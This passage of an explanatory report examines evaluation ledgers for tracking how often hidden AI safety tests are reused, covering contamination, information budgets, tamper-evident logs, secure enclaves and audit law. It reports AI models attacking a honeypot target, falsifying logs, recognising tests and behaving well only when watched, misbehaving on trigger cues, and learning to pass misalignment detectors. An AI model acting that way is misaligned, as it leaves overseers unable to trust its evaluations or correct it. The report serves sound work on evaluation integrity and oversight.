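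Items can also leave the owner's control when the owner tests a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers, as happens with the ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles. A ledger could record which items went to which company and when, but not whether anybody there kept a copy.

### Published tests in training data

Once a test is public, copies and discussions of it can end up in the text that developers collect for training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models before post-training) on 20 benchmarks. After answering one test question, some of the models wrote out others that were not in the prompt, along with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test.

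The study then rescored every model with the reproduced items marked wrong. Average scores fell by 1.3 to 16.6 points, and ERNIE dropped from first place to last. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100% to under 4%, which probably understates its programming ability.

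Controlled experiments measure the effect of exposure more directly, but their results vary:

- Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, added copies of a mathematics test to the training data of small models. Up to ten copies made little difference to the score, but about 100 copies produced nearly perfect scores. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.
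- Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used larger models and 2,048 new programming tasks, each of which depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could know only from training. Exposure to the facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gains were almost as large on reworded tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tasks had a different structure.

The difference may arise partly because Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce long memorised solutions, while Singh's had to recall only one fact that remained correct after rewording. In any case, an auditor has no fixed number of points to deduct for each exposed item.

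This exposure is also hard to find. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for items equivalent in content to problems in two programming tests. They found matches for every problem in one test and at least 76% of the problems in the other. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. They estimated that such matches make up about four in every 10,000 training items. Training on reworded items from the MuSR benchmark at that rate still raised scores on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points.

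These experiments all measured abilities, so they do not show how much exposure would change scores on tests of refusing requests or resisting temptation. Even text that contains no test items may affect safety scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data lowered measured misalignment in base models, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it.

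A ledger could record when a test became public and when each model's training data ended. Kutasov and colleagues used this kind of check when they experimented on models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The dates can rule out copies of a published test, but not earlier training material that resembles it.

### Models that recognise a test

A brand-new test can mislead if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. This became the main dispute over OpenAI's hacking test, which included a planted target that GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked and Astra never did. The news outlet Transformer reports that OpenAI used the result to reassure the public before the launch.

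OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted targets and that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. The company also measured how often its models reasoned about how they would be graded, rewarded or monitored, which it calls metagaming. It says tests where models do this "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals". Astra did it often on the honeypot test, mostly by reasoning about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

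In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Astra probably recognised the honeypot. He thinks a 50% to 75% fall in misbehaviour would have been good news, but a fall to zero where the model would certainly be caught suggests that it has learned when not to misbehave. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspects that OpenAI has been "papering over specific problems" by training against the misbehaviour it detected, but he guesses that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

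Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques developed long before the incident, and that the honeypot test was unlike anything in Astra's reinforcement learning. Chen also pointed to gains in other tests, including simulations of ordinary coding work, where Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned being in a test.

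So the models' expressed awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement in the simulations. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and the exclusion would miss such cases. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

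Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, the exercises would overstate the danger. The institute does not yet know how much this belief influenced Astra's actions.

Models can become more aware of tests without seeing the test items. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed an earlier model, o3, through training meant to improve its abilities. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment training. A ledger of access to the test would not have shown this increase.

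Later training can make the problem harder to see. In a test that tempts models to falsify logs, o3's rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of that stage and release. Its rate of reasoning about graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders and oversight.

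A ledger could record the rate of expressed awareness beside each score, as OpenAI and Apollo already do for some tests. Readers could then give less weight to scores with high rates. But deducting awareness from a budget of bits would make no sense, because the budget measures how much information about the test items reaches the developer.

A model can also pass an unused test without recognising it, if the test lacks the cues that trigger its bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on harmful material, such as insecure code, and then on examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting models could pass standard safety tests but misbehaved when prompts contained cues from the harmful training. A tester would have to include those cues in the prompts to find this fault, and records of the test's past use would not identify them.

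## What would an evaluation ledger record, and how would it charge?

An evaluation ledger would record how many scores each hidden test has returned and who saw them. An auditor could use these records to calculate an upper limit on the error that reused scores may have caused. Such a ledger is only a design for frontier models, although researchers and a medical regulator have published many of its parts.

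### Published proposals for rationing a test

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a budget for test access into a software tool. Continuous integration means automatically testing every change to a program, and ease.ml/ci does this for machine learning models. The test's owner sets the pass condition, the tolerable error and the number of times developers may use the test, such as 32. The tool calculates how many test items the owner must supply, then reports to developers only whether each new model passed. After the 32 uses, it alerts the owner that a new test is needed, and the developers can have the old items for practice.

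The calculation allows for all 2^32 possible sequences of 32 verdicts. To keep the error within 5 points with 99.99% probability, the owner needs 6,279 items. To keep it within 1 point, the owner needs about 157,000, or about 63,000 if the tool sends the verdicts to somebody outside the development team, because developers can't adapt to verdicts they never see. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 evaluations reasonable, since two to four engineers can label that many items in a day at two seconds each. Writing realistic sabotage scenarios takes an expert much longer per item.

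The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, faces the same problem with software that marks possible abnormalities in scans. Its non-binding guidance from 2022 discourages makers from testing new versions on old cases. For makers who do so anyway, it recommends an audit trail and several controls:

- Pick the test cases at random from a larger collection that keeps growing.
- Set a small, fixed limit on the number of times any case can serve in a test.
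- Retire cases that come from outdated equipment or imaging methods.
- Keep the cases away from the people who develop the algorithm, and give them only summary results.
- Log who accessed the data each time, the test conditions and the summary results.

The audit trail should also cover results the maker never reported to the agency. In a safety test, these would include the scores of checkpoints the developer abandoned.

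### What an entry would contain

An entry for a frontier model would need more detail than one in the FDA's log. The table shows an invented entry for a test of how often a model complies with dangerous requests.

| Field | Example | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation version | Version 3, 950 items | Shows which earlier results came from the same items |
| Model checkpoint | Checkpoint 14, saved before the run | Shows that the team fixed the model before seeing its score |
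| Purpose and stage | Tracking progress, midway through post-training | Separates development from release decisions |
| Requested by | Safety training team | Links runs by people who share results |
| Possible answers | One exact score, 951 values | Determines the charge |
| Answer and recipients | 4.2%, sent to six named staff | Shows whose later work may depend on it |
| Effect | Team added training data on weapons requests | Shows which results shaped the model or its release |
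| Items exposed | None | Shows which items the owner must retire |
| Charge | 9.9 bits, bringing the total to 29.9 | Gives the current bound on the error |

Staff have to list the possible answers before the run, because the charge depends on every answer the run could have given. If they filled in this field afterwards, a team that had looked at eight category scores might record only the average. The entry should also begin when the run does. *RSI-PDEbench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write programs to solve physics equations, allows 90 validation submissions across three groups of tasks. It counts each submission when its evaluation starts, so an agent that abandons a disappointing run halfway has still used one.

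The charge can be much lower when the recorded recipients don't include the training team. Suppose the training team fixes twenty checkpoints in advance, and a release committee privately receives an exact score for each and picks the best. The final model then depends on the test only through the choice of one checkpoint out of twenty, which is log₂(20), or 4.3 bits. If the training team had seen all twenty scores and continued working, the charge would have been about 198 bits. If a committee member later tells the team the scores, the owner has to add the difference.

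The "effect" field should never reduce the charge. Staff who believe they ignored a score may still have followed a promising direction because of it, and nobody can rule that out from a log. The field is more useful for deciding which results to recheck first.

### Four ways to charge

The owner could charge for runs, bits, ε or exposed items. The next table applies each rule to five events on a test of 950 items in eight categories.

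| Event | Runs | Bits | ε | Items retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pass/fail verdict | 1 | 1 | No finite value | 0 |
| Exact overall score | 1 | 9.9 | No finite value | 0 |
| Eight exact category scores | 1 | 55.2 | No finite value | 0 |
| Overall score with Laplace noise, to the nearest 0.1 points | 1 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Staff read 50 items | 0 | Thousands | No finite value | 50 |

Runs are easy to count, and a count is enough if a test always returns the same kind of answer. If the kind of answer varies, the count is misleading, because a verdict and a table of category scores each count as one run even though the table reveals more. In Allouah and Duchi's attacks, feedback on many criteria produced false winners about twice as often as a single score did.

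Counting bits captures this difference and works with exact answers. It works badly for items that people have read, because a single transcript can use up the whole budget. Retirement handles those items directly but doesn't limit scores, and a test could return 10,000 exact scores without anyone reading an item. The two rules therefore work well together if the ledger counts bits for answers and retires items that people have read.

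Charging in ε is harder because releasing an exact score has no finite ε. If a developer has already received an exact score of 4.2%, adding noise to the ledger's copy doesn't change what the developer knows. An auditor therefore can't work out a privacy ledger afterwards from records of exact scores.

Language models often respond differently to the same prompt, which makes an exact score partly random, but this randomness doesn't guarantee a finite ε. Suppose a model always fails item 7, and the owner replaces that item with one the model always passes. The highest number of failures that was possible before the swap is now impossible. Changing one item has reduced the probability of that result from positive to zero, which no finite ε allows.

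Planning the noise in advance can make scores on small tests very imprecise. Suppose 24 results on 950 items share a total ε of 0.2, which would almost certainly keep the test score within 20 points of the truth. Under basic composition, the noise in each overall score would have a standard deviation of 18 points. On a test of 12,000 items it would be 1.4 points, so ε is a more realistic unit for large tests. An owner who gives some noisy answers and some exact ones can convert both to max-information, a common unit introduced by Dwork and colleagues, but the total may be a very loose bound.

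### A ledger for 1,000 items

Suppose an owner has 1,000 items. Before any run, the owner picks 50 at random for staff to read, so they can see what the test is like and check the grading. Those 50 never count towards a score. The owner uses the other 950 to return 24 results while the developer works on a model: 20 pass/fail verdicts, three exact scores and one table of category scores. The 950 items fall into eight categories, six with 119 items and two with 118.

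The bound on the error is again the limit from counting answers:

α = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2n))

Here n is 950, and β, the permitted chance of failure, is 0.05.

| Results | Calculation | Bits added | Total bits | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 20 verdicts | 20 × log₂(2) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 9.6 |
| Three exact scores | 3 × log₂(951) | 29.7 | 49.7 | 14.2 |
| One category table | 6 × log₂(120) + 2 × log₂(119) | 55.2 | 104.9 | 20.1 |

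At the start, the bound is √(3.69/1,900) = 0.044. At the end, b ln 2 is 104.9 × 0.693 = 72.7, so the bound is √((72.7 + 3.69)/1,900) = 0.201. If the developer's final model then fails on 5% of the 950 items, a true failure rate as high as 25% would still be consistent with the guarantee.

The category table accounts for more than half of the charge. If the owner had named only the worst category instead, this would have released 3 bits and the final bound would have been 14.5 points. The category scores are also less informative to the developer than they seem, because each depends on only about 119 items. After 105 bits, the bound for a single category is 57 points.

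Because the owner chose the 50 retired items at random, they would include two or three of a model's 50 failures on average, and its measured failure rate would stay close to 5%. If staff instead retired the 50 items that the model had failed, they would hide its failures, just as replacing those items would, and a consistent model's measured rate would drop from 5% to zero. Under a similar FDA rule for adding cases, device makers may add ones that doctors find difficult but should not choose cases by how the device performed on them.

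Random choice isn't enough if the items resemble each other. When twenty items are rewordings of one scenario, somebody who reads one has more or less read them all, so the owner should retire the whole group.

### What a bound of 20 points means

A bound of 20 points means that the score no longer has a useful guarantee, not that anyone has overfitted. The calculation assumes a developer who exploits every bit. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021), which describes the same kind of pass/fail budget, names this worst-case assumption as its main limitation. Real developers may overfit much less. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents one-bit feedback on five classification tasks, the reused and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points, well inside the bounds in every case. But those tests had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, so the result is weak evidence about a test of 950.

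Part of the 20 points comes from using a simple formula. Bertran and colleagues also use a tighter one for answers that are either right or wrong, which helps most when failures are rare. If a model fails on 5% of the 950 items after 105 bits, the tighter formula puts its true failure rate below about 18.5%. If the model has no failures, the limit is 7.7%, compared with 0.4% if nobody had used the test before. The last two figures would help an auditor judge a claim of zero failures more than the general bound would.

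To find out whether the score is inflated, the owner has to test the final model on fresh items. The earlier 105 bits don't affect that result, so with 500 fresh items the simple formula gives a bound of 6.1 points. The FDA asks makers who reuse cases to report results for reused and new cases separately. It accepts that the smaller groups will have wider margins of error, because even a rough comparison can show whether a maker has tuned its software to the old cases.

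Suppose the model fails on 5% of the 950 old items and 11% of 200 fresh ones from the same pool. The 6-point difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, which would be strong evidence of overfitting. A failure rate of 5.5% on the fresh items would be reassuring, and the developer could quote it without referring to the ledger, but the fresh items would then need their own account.

### Planning the uses by stage

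An owner can get more from the same items by deciding early which results the developer will need at each stage. At first, a team mostly wants to know whether a change helped. One-bit verdicts were enough for that with Bertran and colleagues' agents.

Stopping rules reduce the charge for verdicts further. The agents could submit at most 50 models and had to stop after seven improvements, so only about 16 million sequences of verdicts are possible, and the charge is 24 bits instead of 50. On a test of 5,000 items, the bound grows from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 for the seventh record.

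Exact scores are more useful later, when the team has only a few candidates left and needs to know how often each one fails. For the release decision, the owner needs items that nobody has used. If the owner holds back a random 300 of the 950 items for this purpose, the other 24 results come from the remaining 650. The bound on those results rises from 20 points to 24, but the release check has a bound of about 8 points.

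AI research agents already work under similar rules. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a project in which agents look for cheaper ways to run other agents, reserves one benchmark for the end. The researchers freeze the system and the acceptance rule before using it, and they reject a candidate that fails instead of improving it further. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lets its agents search without restriction, then scores the frozen selections once.

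A frontier developer whose model fails the release check will probably want to try again. A few more attempts do little harm to the reserve if each returns only a verdict. If the developer has up to five attempts and stops at the first pass, there are six possible outcomes, or 2.6 bits, and the bound rises from 7.8 points to 9.6.

The developer's actions between attempts matter more. A post on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, describes a case in which only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains against the test instead, the chance probably stays near 10%, according to the post, because misaligned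 models learn to pass.

The ledger would charge a few bits in both cases, so an auditor could tell them apart only from the "effect" field. The example favors the patient developer, though, because it assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. The developer would also have to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes.

### Caps and running totals

A cap on the total charge could discourage useful tests. A team with two verdicts left might decide not to test a checkpoint that seems slightly odd, and so miss an early sign of danger. A curator who refuses a privacy query makes the people in the data safer, but refusing a safety test may leave everybody worse off.

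Caps are also hard to enforce. Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *The Everlasting Database*, consider it nearly impossible to limit each user's queries, because people can open extra accounts, work in groups or learn from published results. A team inside a company that had used up its allowance could build an unofficial copy of the test, and the ledger would then record less of the team's testing than before.

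Scientists who reuse open data sets face a similar choice. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) compares ways to limit false positives when many people run statistical tests on the same data. One method works like a cap. All the tests share a 5% chance of a false positive, and each test gets half of what remains, so the tenth needs a p-value below about 0.00005. Another method works like a debt. The tenth test only needs a p-value below 0.005, a tenth of the usual threshold, and nobody has to stop testing. But the upper bound on the chance of at least one false positive keeps rising, to about 26% after 100 tests.

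In Thompson and colleagues' simulations, the capped method was worse at detecting real effects that came late in the series. That is a serious weakness for safety tests, because the release decision comes last.

An odometer, which reports the total so far without stopping anyone, avoids these problems with little loss of precision. Without a cap, the developer can decide when to stop after seeing the results, so the bound has to hold at every possible total. The owner can ensure this by assigning a fraction 1/((b + 1)(b + 2)) of β to each possible total of b bits. These fractions add up to 1. In the example of 950 items, this raises the final bound from 20.1 points to 21.2.

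An odometer doesn't require anyone to act on its reading. A developer could go on quoting scores even after the bound had reached 40 points. Woodworth and colleagues propose charging for queries instead of limiting them. Their database keeps two samples and answers from one of them, with a little noise, as long as the two roughly agree. If they disagree, the query has probably overfitted, and whoever asked it must pay for new samples three times as large. The charge for other queries falls as more are asked. To keep answers within 5 points, it is up to 38,400 new items for the first query and up to 38 for the thousandth.

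This scheme would need about 73,000 items to start, far more than most safety tests have. But an owner could apply its principle without its mechanism by having a team pay for replacement items when its models do clearly worse on fresh items than on the old ones. Teams could then test freely as long as they did no damage.

Limiting the answers that reach the training team, rather than the number of runs, also helps. Safety staff could test a checkpoint every day for a year, keep the scores to themselves and warn the training team only if the failure rate passed a preset level. With at most three warnings, the year's testing would release about 23 bits, and the bound on 950 items would be about 10 points. If a fourth warning were needed, the staff should give it and let the total rise.

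A firm limit makes more sense for the reserve. People can still test the model on the other items while the reserve stays closed, and once the reserve's results have guided several rounds of changes, the owner would have to write new items to replace it.

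## Who could check such a ledger?

These totals are correct only if every run has an entry. Suppose the developer in the 950-item example also obtained ten exact scores and left them out of the ledger. The ledger would still show about 105 bits and a bound of 20 points, but the developer would have received about 204 bits, for which the bound is 28 points. An auditor who reads only the ledger could not detect the omission.

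### What a hash chain proves

Software can make it hard to alter a log without being noticed by using hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a prototype log that links its entries in a chain by computing each entry's hash from that entry's contents and the hash of the entry before it. An auditor's program recomputes the hashes in order and reports the first mismatch.

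Suppose a ledger has 24 entries, and the developer changes entry 17 from a table of category scores to a single verdict. Entry 17 no longer matches its hash. The developer could recompute every hash from entry 17 onwards, and the new chain would pass the check. But if the auditor had received the hash of entry 20 before the change, the new hash of entry 20 would not match it.

None of this reveals a run that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs of AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no log kept by the audited party can establish its own completeness. A developer that obtained 24 results and logged them all would have the same ledger if it had obtained a 25th and left it out, so an auditor can't tell from the ledger which happened. Evidence of one missing run is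 enough to refute a claim that the ledger is complete, but confirming the claim requires a record that somebody else keeps.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on records of what AI agents had done. They made the software that runs an agent falsify the record while writing it. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

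They also kept a second log, outside that software, of the messages to and from the model. Comparing the two logs on one set of runs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An AI model that read altered records from another set, without the second log, noticed about half of the changes. The second log also exposed unplanned gaps in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used agent program, which had dropped some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 runs.

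The second log worked because the researchers kept it at a point that every message had to pass through. Evaluation runs have no such point if the developer holds both the model and the test items, because its staff can run the test on any suitable computer.

### Who holds the test

When the developer holds the test, the team that operates the developer's computers could provide a second record. Zhao treats another team's records as independent if the audited team cannot alter them. Comparing the two records would reveal entries the evaluation team forgot, but not entries the company wanted to hide.

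An outside custodian could instead hold the items and run every test, giving it its own record of every score it returned. But the prompts would still reach the developer's servers, where somebody could save them. The ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles carry the same risk. Contracts and promises not to log the prompts reduce this risk, but the custodian cannot check that the developer has honored them.

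The custodian could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that stolen weights could threaten national security.

A secure enclave offers a way around this. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

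1. One party rents a computer with an enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software in the enclave. Both parties check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted. Each party must approve the code that will run.
4. The enclave runs the test and sends the results only to the parties who are supposed to receive them.

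If either party wants to hide part of its code, the enclave can restrict that part to a list of approved functions that cannot send data out.

This arrangement could also produce the ledger. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes recording an enclave's signed results in a log that accepts only additions, so that anyone can detect a later deletion. If the approved program released a score only after writing an entry in the log, nobody could obtain a score from it without leaving a record. A developer without a copy of the test items would then need the custodian's help to run the test secretly.

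| Arrangement | Who could run the test without an entry | What an auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds the test and keeps the log | Anyone at the company who can reach the items | The company's own records |
| A custodian tests the model on the developer's servers | The custodian, or a developer who saved the prompts | The custodian's log and the developer's promise |
| The test and the model meet in an enclave | The custodian | The custodian, the chip maker and the approved software |

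### Trials of secure enclaves

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open model, as a stand-in for its own, and the test was five rows of a biology data set. The trial showed that the software could work, but neither side had a secret to protect.

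In August 2026, Google announced trials in which the developer and the evaluators both had real secrets to protect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

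The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against its users, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the proof of which software was running. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them. Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, disclose them and plan to address them.

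The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing cost. The main obstacles were legal agreements and code review, which matters for a ledger that has to cover every routine run. The trial used a small model on a single graphics processor, while the largest models would need many connected machines. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

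### What privacy researchers have tried

Privacy researchers have concentrated on getting organisations to publish their privacy parameters. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) proposed an Epsilon Registry, a public collection of details about how organisations use differential privacy. For years the closest thing to it was a blog post, *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, whose main list includes only projects that have published their parameters.

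A proper registry of differential privacy deployments now exists. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan studied what practitioners thought of the idea in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), and their research shaped the format of the registry's entries. In December 2025, NIST published a draft report on the project, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, by Altman, Ayalde and colleagues. As OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* explains, practitioners had struggled to develop good practice because they could see little of what others were doing.

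There is no good evidence yet that the registry has changed anyone's choice of ε. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026) lists better norms and stronger incentives among its goals, but the registry is only about a year old. Disclosure can also push ε up, as it did after users responded to the Census Bureau's demonstration data for 2020.

NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, Special Publication 800-226, warn against judging a system by ε alone. The protection also depends on what counts as one record, whether the software works correctly and who can access the raw data. Readers would find a published total of 105 bits just as hard to interpret unless they also knew how many items the test had, who received the answers and who kept the count.

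### What auditors ask to see

Recent proposals would give auditors much of the access they need to check a ledger but do not call for developers to keep one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting auditors see model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. It defines four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they would need to do roughly that to certify a developer's own ledger as complete. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

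*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could examine training environments, assessment results and the logs of AI agents, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Neither proposal's summary includes a recommendation to count how often a developer has used each test.

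An embedded evaluator could still check a ledger by borrowing a method from financial auditing and tracing independent documents into it. Suppose the evaluator picks 30 evaluation scores at random from staff messages and meeting notes, then looks in the ledger for the run behind each one. If 10% of such runs were missing from the ledger, the evaluator would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing run. The method fails if staff avoid writing about unlogged runs.

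Embedded assessments have been short so far. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face incident, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

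When a company refuses access, an auditor may be able to use other resources instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries and network size. More queries and larger networks helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to internals mattered more for detecting a developer who had substituted one response for another. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to logs, but suggest it as an extension.

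Querying the finished model can only partly substitute for checking the ledger. An auditor can't learn from queries how often the developer ran a test, but with enough fresh test items they can find out whether the reported score is inflated, which may matter more.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring such records. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management work for at least ten years. These records could include evaluation runs, but this duty does not require companies to log every one. The code is also voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. The EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but this concerns the systems'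 operation rather than their developers' use of tests.

US states have concentrated on assessments and audits. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, but not to log the runs behind them. Illinois' SB 315 requires an annual independent audit of compliance. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to keep records of the tests and results used in a safety assessment, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, but not of every score seen during development. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the clause shows what a legislature can ask for more reliably than it shows what developers must now do.

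A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to undergo an annual audit and give the auditor all the records reasonably necessary for it. The very largest would also need continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. Both the developer and that organisation would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

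The bill's sections on transparency and verification do not require developers to log each evaluation run. An auditor could demand an existing ledger, but a company that had never kept one would have nothing to hand over. However, the bill lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for assessments, so the department could require a ledger by regulation.

### Trade secrets and security

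Companies have reasons to resist outside scrutiny. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data-sharing required by a bipartisan federal AI bill "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another, and that supervising them takes up staff time.

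Supporters of audits reply that other industries already manage these risks. Companies can make auditors read documents on site, restrict what they copy and bar them from joining a competitor for a period. The FRONTIER Act would allow limits on note-taking and removing material. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also recommend audit trails that record which files an evaluator opened. An evaluation ledger would apply similar record-keeping to the developer.

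A ledger is less sensitive than a model's weights, but its dates could still reveal a training schedule, and its notes on what staff did after each score could reveal how the company improves its models. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries and lets the owner disclose them one at a time. A developer could likewise keep the notes in an evaluation ledger encrypted until an auditor needed them, but it would have to disclose every charge so that the auditor could check the total.
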